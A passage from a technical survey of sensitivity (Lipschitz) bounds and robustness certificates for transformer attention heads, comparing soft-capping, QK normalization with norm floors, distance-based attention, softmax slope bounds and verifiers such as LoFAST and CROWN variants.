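| Soft-capping, B = 50 | 50 | 67 | 6,667 |
| QK normalization, g = 1, floor 0.000001 | 1 | 6.7 million | 67 million |
| QK normalization, g = 1, floor 1 | 1 | 7 | 67 |
| The same, with values clipped to between −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The head with the tiny floor has by far the highest sensitivity in the table, even though its logit cap is as tight as one could reasonably choose. When the first token moves from −0.000001 to 0.000001, its normalized query flips from −1 to 1, and for M = 10 the output jumps from −4.05 to 4.05. With no floor, the same jump would occur however small the move across 0, so no Lipschitz constant would exist even with bounded values.

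The implementation in *One QK Channel, Many Sources* adds 10⁻⁶ to the mean square, which near 0 acts like a floor of √10⁻⁶ = 0.001. For M = 10, the rate would then be about 6,700 instead of 6.7 million.

Pre-normalization gives every token vector in a transformer a standard length, but it does not rule out short queries. The query matrix of a head in Llama-2-70B maps 8,192 numbers to 128, so it sends at least 8,064 independent directions to 0. A token vector of standard length that points in one of these directions has a query of length 0. Ordinary text may never produce such a vector, but a certificate for all inputs has to allow for it.

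### Premises that together suffice

Four premises together make a head with QK normalization Lipschitz:

1. The value vectors have bounded length.
2. Queries and keys have a norm floor above zero.
3. The scale g is bounded.
4. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values have finite norms.

Suppose the token vectors move a little. Because the matrices have finite norms, the queries, keys and values move by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. Dividing the queries and keys by a length of at least r magnifies their movement by at most a factor of 1/r. Each logit is g times the dot product of two vectors no longer than 1, so it moves by at most g times the sum of those vectors' movements. Luo and colleagues prove that the attention weights then move by at most half as much as the logits, measured in Euclidean length. Because the values are bounded, this change in the weights has a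 bounded effect on the output. Adding the direct effect of the moving values gives a finite total, which is calculated in the next section.

The argument needs every premise. Without bounded values, the rate in the example grows with M, and without a floor the output jumps. The rate also grows in proportion to g and, when the query is shorter than the floor, to the query weight. For a finished model, the premises about g and the matrices hold automatically.

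The norm floor can come from the code or from the certificate. If an input's query has length 5, the query matrix has norm 2, and the token vector can move by at most 0.5, then the query's length stays at least 5 − 2 × 0.5 = 4 throughout the certified set. A floor of 4 is far better than one of 0.001. Getting the floor this way needs no change to the network, but it works only for inputs whose queries and keys are long enough to begin with.

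Soft-capping meets none of the conditions needed to bound sensitivity. QK normalization gives a lower bound on the norms it divides by if the code includes one, but the bound on the values has to come from elsewhere, usually from pre-normalization.

### The objection from pre-normalization

Pre-normalization also bounds the tokens themselves, which may make bounding the logits unnecessary. If the inputs to attention are bounded and the weights are fixed, even ordinary dot-product attention has a finite local Lipschitz constant, without a cap or QK normalization. *On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021) proves that attention is Lipschitz on compact domains, which are closed and bounded sets of inputs. Kim and colleagues agree that bounded inputs are enough, but they note that the constant may be too large to be useful and that each layer's inputs lie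 in a different range, which depends on the layers before it.

Castin and colleagues deal with the second difficulty by pointing out that the tokens entering attention lie in a ball whose radius R depends only on the parameters of the normalization layer, even in the original transformer, which normalizes after each block. Let ‖W_V‖ be the norm of the value matrix, and let B = ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖ R² / √h, the bound on the logits that follows from the weights and the radius. In this notation, their theorem for a head that reads n tokens gives the constant

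√3 × ‖W_V‖ × √(B² (4n + 1) + n).

For heads that attend only to the current token and earlier ones, as in text generation, 4n + 1 becomes n + 1. In the three-token example with M = 10, R is 10 and B is 100, so the theorem gives a bound of about 625. The true sensitivity at the example's input is 67.

In this formula, a smaller logit bound B does give a smaller constant, roughly in proportion, because B comes from the length of the tokens and the size of the weights, which also limit how fast the logits can change. Replacing B with a soft-cap's bound of 50 would not be valid.

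The matrix norms that Emadi reports for GPT-2 XL give an average logit bound of about 16,600. With that bound and 1,024 tokens, the formula for text generation gives a constant of about 920,000‖W_V‖. If ‖W_V‖ were 1, the theorem would guarantee that the head's output moves by less than 1 only if a token vector moved by less than about a millionth.

The best reply to the objection is that QK normalization makes the logit cap independent of the weight norms. With a fixed scale g, a designer can choose the cap before training, whereas for an ordinary head they don't know B until training ends.

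QK normalization caps the logits in advance, but their rate of change still depends on the weights, through the ratio of the query matrix's norm to the length of the actual query. Doubling the matrix doubles both and leaves the ratio unchanged, unless the floor is active. But a matrix that stretches some directions 1,000 times as much as others can still give a large ratio, whatever the value of g. For a query close to 0, QK normalization can even make a pre-normalized head more sensitive than it was.

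Castin and colleagues also show that much of the constant does not come from changes in the logits. If n − 1 tokens all give nearly their full weight to one token, a small change in that token's value moves n − 1 outputs by nearly the same amount, so the combined output moves about √(n − 1) times as far. They prove that the constant on the ball is at least √(n − 1)/2 when the value matrix is the identity and n is not astronomically large. For 1,025 tokens, this lower bound is 16. Limiting the logits to between −8 and 8 would leave most of this effect in place, because a logit difference of 16 still lets one token among a thousand take more than 99.9% of the weight.

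They tested the theory on GPT-2 and BERT by estimating the local Lipschitz constant of whole attention layers at sequences of 2 to 100 tokens, taken from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. For BERT and a GPT-2 with random weights, the constant grew roughly like the fourth root of the sequence length, a factor of 2.7 between 2 and 100 tokens. On sequences designed to make it large, it grew like the square root, a factor of 7.1. In the trained GPT-2, it could grow even faster on ordinary text, which they attribute to the norms of its token vectors changing with sequence length.

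These bad sequences go directly into the attention layer, so the test does not show whether any text could produce them. In one of the two constructions, one token also has twice the length of each of the others. A ball allows this, but a normalization layer that gives every token the same length would never produce it. The lower bound could therefore overstate the worst case for a real layer.

Steep inputs are also rare. Castin and colleagues fix the number of tokens and multiply all tokens by a growing factor. For almost every arrangement of tokens, the local constant then approaches at most ‖W_V‖ √n. Each query has one best key, which soon takes all the weight, and after that small movements no longer change the weights. The exceptions, in which two keys tie for the best score, have zero volume. In the three-token example with M = 100, the rate is 6,667 when the first token is at 0 and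 only 0.46 when it is at 0.1. Random sampling will almost never hit the steep strip near 0, but a certificate that covers 0 has to use 6,667.

For very long sequences, the same paper gives the bound ‖W_V‖ (1 + 3B) e^(2B), which does not depend on n. With B = 1, this is about 30 times ‖W_V‖ at any length, whereas the other formula gives 122 times ‖W_V‖ at 1,000 tokens. With B = 8, it is about 220 million times ‖W_V‖. Sequences with one token in one place and all the others in another come close to this exponential growth, but only when the number of tokens is itself exponential in the size of the logits.

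All these constants measure movement after normalization. A certificate for the residual stream also needs the sensitivity of the normalization layer, and that depends on a floor as well. Castin and colleagues treat normalization as a projection onto a sphere, and this projection magnifies small movements of a vector of length 0.001 by up to 1,000. Kim and colleagues bound the constant of layer normalization when the code adds a small number ε to the variance before taking the root. Measuring changes by their largest entry, they get at most

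(largest gain) × (d² − 2) / (d √ε)

for vectors of d entries. With 768 entries, gains of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is about 768,000. They call the bound loose, but the factor 1/√ε is not an artefact: a vector whose entries are all equal has a variance of 0, and near it the layer magnifies small deviations by exactly 1/√ε, here 1,000. So pre-normalization does not avoid the norm floor. It moves the floor from the queries and keys to the token vectors.

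### Scoring by distance instead of dot product

Kim and colleagues also propose a head that needs neither bounded inputs nor a logit cap. Their L2 attention replaces the dot product by the squared distance between query and key:

logit = −‖q − k‖² / √h.

The logit is never positive, and it decreases without bound as the query and key move apart. The head is still Lipschitz over all inputs if queries and keys use the same projection matrix.

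For example, if the tokens are 0, M and −M and all weights equal 1, the first token's logits are 0, −M² and −M². For M = 100, the distant tokens have logits of −10,000 and practically no attention weight, so the output changes at a rate of 1 with respect to the first token. Tokens at a moderate distance matter more, but this rate never exceeds about 1.65. It stays bounded because each token's distance to itself is 0, so its own logit is always the highest, and because a distant token's attention weight shrinks much faster than the square of its distance grows.

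This argument fails if the query and key matrices differ. Kim and colleagues show this by choosing the other tokens so that every key lies equally far from the query. All weights are then equal, and the sensitivity grows with the square of the distance, as in the original counterexample. The proof also requires each head to multiply its output by the shared matrix and its transpose, which they consider nearly harmless because the value matrix transforms the output anyway. The result also holds with masking if every token can attend to itself.

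The constant still contains the norms of the weight matrices, so it is not known before training, and it grows with the number of tokens. If one measures changes by their largest entry, the factor that depends on the length is

4c + 1/√h, where c solves c × e^(c+1) = n − 1.

For heads with 64 entries, this factor is about 18 at 1,024 tokens and 42 at a million. When changes are measured by Euclidean length, the proved constant grows faster, roughly like √n × log n. For the version that measures changes by their largest entry, Kim and colleagues searched for the worst inputs to a one-dimensional head with 100 to 1,000 tokens and found sensitivities that grew at nearly the same rate as the bound.

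They tested how the change affects performance on a small task, predicting text character by character on the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus. Replacing the dot product with the distance hardly changed the test loss as long as queries and keys kept separate matrices, but this version has no Lipschitz guarantee. Sharing the matrix made the loss slightly worse, and doubling its size to restore the number of parameters did not help. With a fixed learning rate and two layers, the loss was 1.061 for ordinary attention and 1.168 for L2 attention with a shared matrix. The gap closed with more layers. Ordinary attention reached its best loss of 1.017 at eight layers and failed to train beyond ten, while L2 attention reached 1.008 at twelve layers and trained stably up to eighteen.

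A stricter version divides each attention layer by its proved bound, which keeps the layer's constant at 1 or below. Its loss was 1.246 with two layers, and it needed sixteen to reach its best loss, 1.029. The models used vectors of 512 numbers and sentences of at most 288 characters, so the experiment gives little idea of how much performance a large language model would lose by using the shared matrix.

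## The sensitivity constant of a head with normalized queries and keys

Under the four premises above, a head with QK normalization has a finite sensitivity constant:

L ≤ ‖W_V‖ × (1 + R g (‖W_Q‖ / m_q + ‖W_K‖ / m_k)).

R is the largest length of a token vector, g is the scale, and m_q and m_k are the norm floors for queries and keys. The size of a perturbation is the largest change in any token vector. If every token moves by at most ε, even all at once, each output vector of the head moves by at most L × ε. The derivation bounds the change in the attention weights, then the logits, and finally the output.

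### From logits to attention weights

Suppose the logit of each key j changes by a small amount Δⱼ. The key's attention weight pⱼ then changes by pⱼ × (Δⱼ − mean), where the mean is the attention-weighted average of all the Δⱼ. The absolute weight changes therefore add up to the weighted average distance of the Δⱼ from their mean. This sum is at most half the range of the Δⱼ (the largest minus the smallest), and it reaches that bound when half the weight sits at each end. The same bound holds for large logit changes, because a large change is a succession of small ones. If no logit moves by more than D, the range is at most 2D, so the absolute weight changes add up to at most D.

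In the small head with weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, a drift of 0.1 in each logit can therefore change the weights by at most 0.1 in total. The worst drift, which lowers the first logit and raises the other two, changes the weights by 0.092.

Emadi, in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, replaces this bound with an exact value for small changes. If each logit can move by up to D before the division by the temperature τ, the largest possible total change in the weights is D × θ(p)/τ, where

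θ(p) = 4 × the largest value of p(S) × (1 − p(S)) over all groups S of keys,

and p(S) is the weight that the group receives. The worst perturbation raises every logit in one group and lowers all the others, and it moves the most weight when each group holds half. θ is therefore 1 when the keys can be divided into two groups of equal weight, and 0 when one key has all the weight. The distribution (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) is uneven but has θ = 1, because the first and last keys together hold half.

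For the small head, θ is 4 × 0.665 × 0.335 = 0.89 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, θ falls to 0.46, but dividing by the temperature gives 0.92, so the sensitivity at this input hardly changes.

θ drops slowly as attention concentrates. If no key has more than half the weight, θ is at least 8/9, because some group of keys then holds between a third and two thirds. If one key has a weight p above one half, θ equals 4p(1 − p), so it falls below 0.1 only when p exceeds 97.4%.

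Emadi trained language models with 774 million parameters and 36 layers, and found that θ/τ stayed at 1.0 throughout training, in three runs for each of two placements of layer normalization. He concludes that attention does not become less sensitive as it learns. His method of estimating θ tries only some groups of keys, so it can understate θ but not overstate it. The runs lasted only 5,000 steps, or about 330 million tokens. The comparison between layers shows the 95th percentile of θ at three layers, so many distributions could be less sensitive than it suggests. But a certificate has to cover the most sensitive query, so the result is a good reason to assume θ = 1 unless the input itself justifies a smaller value.

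The more familiar softmax constant is 1/2. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that it holds when logits and weights are both measured by Euclidean length, by largest absolute entry or by the sum of absolute entries. For the last two measures, the sensitivity reaches exactly 1/2, for example when one of n keys has the logit ln(n − 1) and the others have 0, which gives that key half the weight. For Euclidean length and more than two keys, the sensitivity gets arbitrarily close to 1/2 but never reaches it.

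The derivation here measures logits by their largest change and weights by the sum of their absolute changes, because using Euclidean length throughout would give a much looser bound. If each of 1,000 logits moves by up to D, the logit vector can move by 31.6D in Euclidean length, and softmax's Euclidean sensitivity constant of 1/2 then limits the weight vector's movement to 15.8D. That limit still allows the absolute changes in the weights to add up to 500D, whereas the direct argument bounds their sum by D.

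### From tokens to logits

Suppose a normalized query moves by a distance u and a normalized key by a distance v. Write q and k for these unit vectors before the move and q′ and k′ for them afterwards. Then

q′ · k′ − q · k = (q′ − q) · k′ + q · (k′ − k).

Each product on the right is the dot product of a change and a unit vector, so the cosine changes by at most u + v and the logit by at most g(u + v).

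Normalizing two vectors of length at least m multiplies the distance between them by at most 1/m. For example, if a query of length 0.1 moves sideways by 0.01, its normalized version moves by about 0.1. To prove the bound, first divide both vectors by m, which multiplies their distance by 1/m and gives vectors of length at least 1. Normalization then moves each of these to the nearest point of the unit ball. The ball is convex, and moving points to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance between them, a fact that Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024) use in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*. The same argument covers code that divides by the larger of the length and a floor m, for queries of any length.

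If a token moves by at most ε, its query moves by at most ‖W_Q‖ε before normalization and by at most ‖W_Q‖ε/m_q afterwards. The same holds for keys. No logit therefore moves by more than

D = g ε (‖W_Q‖ / m_q + ‖W_K‖ / m_k).

### From weights to the output

The change in a query's output has two parts, one from changing the values with the weights fixed and one from changing the weights with the values fixed. In the first part, the output is an average of vectors that each move by at most ‖W_V‖ε, so it also moves by at most ‖W_V‖ε. In the second, the weights change by at most D in total and each value has length at most ‖W_V‖R, so the output moves by at most D‖W_V‖R. Adding the two bounds and dividing by ε gives the formula for L, which does not contain the number of tokens.

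With weight norms of 1, R = 1 and g = 8, the value path always contributes 1, and the attention path depends on the floor:

| Floor for queries and keys | Attention path | Constant L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 160 | 161 |
| 0.008 | 2,000 | 2,001 |

Code that adds 10⁻⁶ to the mean square of a query with 64 entries has a floor of √(64 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.008, as in the last row. Every output vector of this head has length at most 1, so no perturbation can move an output by more than 2. The constant 33 therefore improves on this bound only for tokens that move by less than 0.06, and the constant 161 only for tokens that move by less than 0.012.

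The size of the weights cancels if one writes κ_q for R‖W_Q‖/m_q, the ratio of the longest query that the matrix can produce to the shortest one that the certificate allows, and κ_k for the same ratio for keys:

L ≤ ‖W_V‖ × (1 + g (κ_q + κ_k)).

Neither ratio can be less than 1, so the bound is at least ‖W_V‖(1 + 2g). Larger ratios raise the constant further above this minimum. Lowering the cap g reduces the constant proportionally, except for the part that comes from the value path.

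Real heads are unlikely to have ratios near 1. Suppose a head reads 128 of the 8,192 dimensions of a token vector and scales them all equally. A token vector pointing in a random direction then has a query about √(128/8,192) = 1/8 as long as the longest one. With both ratios at 8 and g = √128 = 11.3, the constant is 182. Some tokens in the certified set may have even shorter queries, and the shortest one sets the floor on query length.

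Earlier published constants for this kind of head are much larger. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents an image model designed for stable training. Its heads normalize queries, keys and values, adding the square of a small floor under the square root. Its bound has a term that grows with the square of the number of tokens. Nair halves that term by using the correct softmax constant. For 1,000 tokens, weight norms of 1, g = 8 and a floor of 0.1, Nair's version is still about 80 million. The argument above gives 170 for the same head, where the value path rises to 10 because the head also normalizes the values. Nair's figure measures all tokens together by Euclidean length. Converting 170 to that measure multiplies it by at most √1,000, so it becomes at most about 5,400.

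### The same head without normalization

The bound that Emadi proves for ordinary attention follows the same path, but the lengths of the vectors now take the place of the scale and the floors. When a query moves, the dot product changes by at most the movement times the length of the key, and the same holds when the key moves. For a single head, and leaving out the matrix that combines several heads, his theorem becomes

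L ≤ ‖W_V‖ × (1 + 2θB/τ), with B = ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ R² / √h.

B is the logit cap that follows from the weights at temperature 1. A certificate must use the largest value of θ over the whole certified set. With θ = τ = 1, the constant is ‖W_V‖(1 + 2B).

This is the minimum for a normalized head, with B in place of g. If both heads have the same cap, the bound with QK normalization is therefore no better, and is usually worse by the average of κ_q and κ_k. An unnormalized head with unit weight norms, R = 1 and a factor of 8 on its dot products has a sensitivity constant of 17, compared with 33 for the normalized head with a floor of 0.5.

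Normalization helps because trained models without it don't have the same cap. In his work on low-precision training, Emadi computed an average B of about 16,600 for GPT-2 XL, which gives a constant of about 33,200‖W_V‖. A normalized head with g = 8 would reach this constant only if its average ratio were above 2,000. For Llama-2-70B, his average B of 423,000 gives about 846,000‖W_V‖, compared with 182‖W_V‖ for the normalized head of that size. These estimates of B depend on the conditions on rotations and norm estimates described earlier, but no plausible correction would close a gap of more than 4,000 times.

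The 33,200 is also far below the 920,000 from Castin and colleagues' theorem for GPT-2 XL at 1,024 tokens. Most of the difference comes from the measure, because the per-token measure leaves out the factor of about √n that appears in Euclidean length when many outputs copy the same token. Converting 33,200 to Euclidean length multiplies it by √1,024 = 32 and gives about 1.06 million, slightly worse than their figure. The per-token measure suits a certificate in which every token can move a little. If an attacker has a fixed total budget for the whole sequence and the next layer depends on all outputs together, the factor √n applies again.

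### What a cap adds to a quadratic constraint

The softmax satisfies a quadratic constraint without any cap. Write Δs for a change in the logits and Δp for the resulting change in the weights, both as vectors. Nair states the constraint at temperature 1 as

Δp · Δs ≥ 2 ‖Δp‖².

The attention weights move in the same direction as the logits, with a slope between 0 and 1/2. Capping the logits can raise the lower end of this interval above 0, which would exclude hypothetical components whose weights do not respond to the logits.

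Some change in the logits always has slope 0, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the weights unchanged. One can therefore subtract the average from Δs, so that its entries add up to zero. For small changes, the product Δp · Δs is then the variance of the entries of Δs under the attention weights. If every weight is at least a, this variance is at least a‖Δs‖², because the plain sum of squared distances from any number c is smallest at c = 0, the average. The variance is also at most a quarter of the squared range, and the squared range is at most 2‖Δs‖². The slope therefore lies between the smallest attention weight and 1/2. For large changes, one averages the slopes along the straight line between the two logit vectors, and every point on that line respects the cap. The constraint becomes

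(Δp − a Δs) · (½ Δs − Δp) ≥ 0.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that the slopes in the different directions lie between successive attention weights, sorted by size. This finer result leads to the same interval. The small head's slopes are 0.119 and 0.371, both above its smallest weight, 0.090.

With a logit cap B, the smallest possible weight among n keys belongs to a key with logit −B when all the others have B. It equals

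a = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(2B)).

For B = 5 and n = 1,000, this lower bound on each weight is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. The constraint is strictly stronger than the one without a cap, but the difference is too small to be of much use in a proof. A smaller cap wouldn't help much, because the weights of 1,000 keys add up to 1, so the smallest can't exceed 0.001. Guaranteeing even half of that would require a B of about 0.35.

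The upper end can also fall, because the slope never exceeds the largest weight. With B = 1 and 1,000 keys, no weight can exceed 0.73%, so the slope is at most 0.0073 instead of 0.5, but the head cannot focus on any one key. At B = 5, one of the 1,000 keys can take 96% of the weight, and the upper end stays close to 0.5.

The norm floor makes a normalized head easier to handle in such a proof because it gives the step from tokens to logits a finite constant. The softmax constraint does not require the cap.

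### Bounds that use the actual attention pattern

The constant 33 comes from setting θ = 1, but an input with concentrated attention allows a smaller θ. In the head with the floor of 0.5, if a query gives one token 99% of its weight and every token can move by 0.005, each logit moves by at most 0.16. The ratio of the top token's weight to the combined weight of the rest starts at 99 and can fall by a factor of at most e^0.32 = 1.38, so the top token keeps at least 98.6%. θ therefore stays below 0.055 over the whole certified set. The attention path contributes about 1.7 instead of 32, which reduces the constant for this query from 33 to about 2.7.

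*Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (2021) already accounts for the attention pattern. Its bound has one term for how uniform the attention weights are and another for the size of the input and the slope of the scores.

Havens and colleagues apply the idea to ordinary dot-product attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant, as Kim and colleagues proved. Havens and colleagues' method, LoFAST, compares every perturbed input with one fixed input, whereas a local Lipschitz constant has to cover every pair of inputs in the neighbourhood, which is more than a certificate needs. LoFAST first holds the attention weights at their values for the fixed input. The output is then linear in the tokens, and the most it can stretch a perturbation is a matrix norm, which we can compute for all heads and the residual connection together. LoFAST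 then adds a cruder bound on the effect of changing weights. This bound uses a softmax constant of 1, so Nair's result would halve it.

For a single attention layer with eight heads and a residual connection, they compared LoFAST with the largest change an attack could find and with the bound from SpecFormer, which trains image transformers to have small weight norms.

| Perturbation size | Largest change found by the attack | LoFAST bound | SpecFormer bound |
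|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0286 | 0.0291 | 16.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.1427 | 0.1462 | 90.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.2860 | 0.2943 | 197.0 |

LoFAST's bound is within 3% of the attack's result, and SpecFormer's is about 600 times larger. But this layer is easy to bound because the model scales down any head input longer than 1 and limits the weight norms. With query and key norms of at most 1 and 48 entries per query, no logit can exceed 0.14 in absolute value, so no key gets more than about a third more weight than another. The weights barely change, and the part that LoFAST calculates exactly accounts for nearly the whole bound. In the normalized head with g = 8 and a floor of 0.5, the attention path, which LoFAST bounds crudely, makes up 32 of the 33. Havens and colleagues also find that their bound loosens as the inputs grow.

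Their network replaces layer normalization with a step that shortens vectors above a set length and leaves shorter ones alone, which never magnifies a perturbation. The same step would suit queries and keys. Shortening queries longer than r to length r, then dividing every query by r, is the same as normalization with a floor of r. If r is close to the typical query length, the head has capped logits and a moderate sensitivity constant, but short queries produce smaller logits than they would with full normalization.

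With this design, Havens and colleagues certified small vision transformers on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. For a three-layer model and a perturbation of size 0.02, LoFAST certified 29.1% of the images in 0.055 seconds each. The general verifier α,β-CROWN, which follows the computation step by step, certified 41.2% but took 6.7 seconds per image. At size 0.05, LoFAST certified 16.0% and the verifier 14.1%. At 0.1, LoFAST certified 3.0%, while the verifier failed with numerical overflow. With five layers, LoFAST certified no images at 0.1. Running LoFAST first and the verifier on the remaining images worked best, and in a separate test at size 0.05 it raised the certified share from 14.35% to 20.03% and cut the time per image from 6.1 to 4.2 seconds.

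Yudin and colleagues bound the sensitivity at a single input. In their theorem, the attention path is proportional to the steepest softmax slope among all queries, which they bound by p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. For the small head, this gives 0.385, close to the true 0.371, while the formula 2p₁(1 − p₁), which they credit to Nair, gives 0.445. On attention patterns from ViT-L, a large image transformer, running on ImageNet photographs, their slope bound was 3.5% too high on average and the other formula 85% too high. For whole heads with 196 tokens, they report a smaller bound than all earlier ones in every head and layer of the model, although in theory their bound can grow faster with the number of tokens than the bound of Castin and colleagues.

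Their theorem applies at one input, so a certificate also has to bound how far the attention pattern can change within the certified set. As they suggest, continuity extends the bound to a neighbourhood, but it doesn't give the neighbourhood's size. For a normalized head, the size can be calculated from the limit D on how far the logits can move, as in the example with 99% of the weight on one token.

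Uniform attention over n keys has a slope of only 1/n in Euclidean length, but when n is even its θ is 1, the highest possible value. With 1,000 equally weighted keys, a small change to one logit hardly moves the weights. But raising half of the logits by 0.01 and lowering the other half by 0.01 shifts the weights by 0.01 in total, as much as with two equally weighted keys. Spreading attention evenly therefore gives no protection along the attention path against perturbations that can move every token.

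This matters for JaSMin, the training penalty that Yudin and colleagues build from their slope bound. The basic version adds to the training loss the logarithm of the bound for each head's most sensitive query, which pushes attention towards either a single token or an even spread. A second version compares the steepest slope with a lower-ranked one and favours an even spread over at least k tokens. Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned an image transformer on CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes, and attacked it with changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value. The basic version raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, from 2.1% to 3.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.1% to 88.8%. With k = 10, accuracy under attack rose to 2.5% and clean accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On Imagenette, an easier set of ten classes, k = 70 raised accuracy under attack from 6.9% to 12.0%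 and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points.

These models remain easy to fool. The experiments support the claim that the attention pattern affects sensitivity, but they provide no certificates. Yudin and colleagues also note that the version with k above 1 does not work directly on models that generate text, because the first tokens have fewer than k keys to attend to.

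## How tight a certificate for one head can be

The constant L covers every attention pattern, so for most inputs it overstates how far the output can move. A certificate for one input can use that input's actual logits and values instead. Its quality depends on the gap, which is how far its bound exceeds the true worst case. Ataei points out that if the gap is unknown, a large bound could mean either a fragile model or a crude method.

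### When only the range of each logit is known

The certificate of 0.630 for the small head assumed logits of 2, 1 and 0 that could each drift by 0.1, and fixed values of 1, 0 and −1. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that a short search finds the exact worst case for any problem of this form. While the other logits stay fixed, the output either only rises or only falls as one logit grows, so the worst case puts every logit at one end of its range. The keys with the highest values, down to some cutoff, get their highest logits, and all the others get their lowest. The search only has to find the cutoff:

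| Keys with raised logits | None | Key 1 | Keys 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.575 | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.575 |

For 100 keys, this means comparing 101 cutoffs instead of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of range ends. The ranges allow every one of these combinations, so no sound method can get a tighter bound from the ranges and values alone.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built the search into CROWN, a verifier that replaces each nonlinear step of a network with straight-line upper and lower bounds and carries those bounds through to the output. Their version keeps CROWN's ranges for the logits but solves the softmax step exactly. They tested it on small image classifiers with one attention layer. When the task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and their version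 certified 77.8%. For models that read each image as 49 patches instead of 16, CROWN certified 46.5% and their version 92.5%. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, CROWN certified 3.3% and their version 12.9%.

The improvement is smaller when a feed-forward network follows the attention layer. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, one model classified 70.8% of the images correctly, and CROWN certified 5.6% of all images at 0.02. Taking the better of the two bounds for each rival class raised the certified share to 14.0%.

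A slower variant, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its lines for each problem. On a block with several heads and a residual connection, it certified 41.0% of images at 0.03, compared with 33.7% for the exact softmax step. At 0.05, it certified 6.7%, compared with 16.3% for the exact softmax step. It took about 3.7 seconds per image instead of 0.07.

Even with an exact softmax step, the bound was 0.205 too low on tiny test problems with a single query. Of that error, 0.157 came from bounding the values separately from the logits, although both depend on the same token. In an example adapted from Ataei, one token has logit 0 and value 0, and the other has logit t/2 and value 1 − 2t, where t is between −0.1 and 0.1. The output is largest at t = −0.1, where the second token has value 1.2 and weight 0.4875, giving 0.585. Separate ranges for the value and the weight also allow 1.2 with 0.5125, which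 gives 0.615, although no t produces this pair.

The output can move by 0.175, so the excess of 0.030 is 17% of the movement. If t varies only between −0.01 and 0.01, both shrink by a factor of about 10, and the excess is still 15% of the movement. Ataei calls such a certificate first order. Its excess never becomes negligible relative to the movement, however small the perturbation. A tighter certificate has to account for which logit goes with which value.

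### Exact answers when the query stands still

If the query is fixed and only the other tokens vary, Ataei can compute the worst case exactly. The head's output is an average weighted by the exponentials of the logits. It can exceed a number λ only if the sum of

exp(logit) × (value − λ)

over all keys can be positive. With a fixed query, each term depends on one token, so one can maximize each term separately and add up the results.

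In the example above, take λ = 0.6. The fixed token contributes −0.6 and the other contributes at most 0.571, at t = −0.1. The sum is negative, so the output never exceeds 0.6. For λ = 0.58 the two terms are −0.580 and 0.590, so the output can exceed 0.58. Testing values of λ in between leads to 0.585, the true worst case. For the heads of GPT-2 small, Ataei's program typically took 0.13 seconds.

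The method also covers word substitutions. Suppose each of 20 words can be replaced by any of 10 candidates, which allows 10²⁰ texts. Solving 10 fixed-query problems, one for each candidate word at the query position, gives the exact worst case. This works directly only for heads in the first layer, because in later layers every token vector depends on several words.

### Why a moving query makes the problem hard

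Moving the query changes all the logits at once, and each logit contains products of the query's movement with a key's movement. Ataei proves that these products alone make exact certification NP-hard, even for a head with two tokens whose values never change. In the proof, every entry of the two token vectors can vary independently within an interval. The logit between the tokens is largest when each free entry is at one end of its interval. Finding the right combination of ends is as hard as the maximum cut problem, which asks how to split a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them.

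Finding an approximate answer can be just as hard. Ataei's next theorem covers the same two-token heads when the score width is between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false, no polynomial-time method can certify all of these heads with a gap of at most 1/200 of the output range, the distance between the largest and smallest possible outputs. Such a method would estimate the largest logit to within 3.8%, which would give a more accurate estimate of the maximum cut than an earlier theorem by Håstad permits.

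A low logit cap does not remove these hard cases. Every logit in the proof of the second theorem lies between −1 and 1, so a cap of 1 would not change them. Soft-capping would not make the exact problem easier either. Since tanh keeps the logits in order, the input with the largest raw logit also has the largest capped logit, and it is just as hard to find. The proofs use ordinary dot products, though, and Ataei doesn't say whether they extend to the cosine scores of QK normalization.

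The theorems show that some heads are hard to certify, but not how hard it is to certify trained heads. They also depend on the shape of the set in which the tokens vary. If the two tokens vary within balls centred on zero instead of boxes, and the values are fixed, the worst case is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open whether this holds for balls with more keys or with values that vary.

### A certificate with a quadratic error

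For a moving query, Ataei constructs a certificate that handles logits and values jointly. It lists the token movements and the attention weights as unknowns and adds a table with an entry for every product of two unknowns. The logits and the output are then linear in the list and the table, because products such as the query's movement times the key's are now entries in the table. The certificate is the largest output over all tables that meet certain conditions, which every table of true products also meets. The main condition is that the table is positive semidefinite, meaning that the square of any weighted sum of the unknowns, computed from the table, is never negative. Standard solvers can handle this problem in polynomial time.

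The certificate represents the softmax through the logarithms of the attention weights. It enforces exactly that each weight is at least the exponential of its logarithm, but it loosens the matching upper bound from the exponential curve to the straight line joining the curve's two ends. If the logarithm can vary over an interval of width w, the line lies above the curve by at most w²/8 times the largest possible weight, which is 0.5% of that weight for w = 0.2, 12.5% for w = 1 and 50% for w = 2.

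The other errors also shrink with the square of the perturbation. For example, halving all movements divides the product of two movements by four. Ataei proves that the whole gap is therefore of second order, and that it is quadratic on some heads, so a better proof could not improve the order. If the accepted gap is made four times smaller, the largest perturbation that meets it only halves, whereas with a first-order certificate it can shrink to a quarter.

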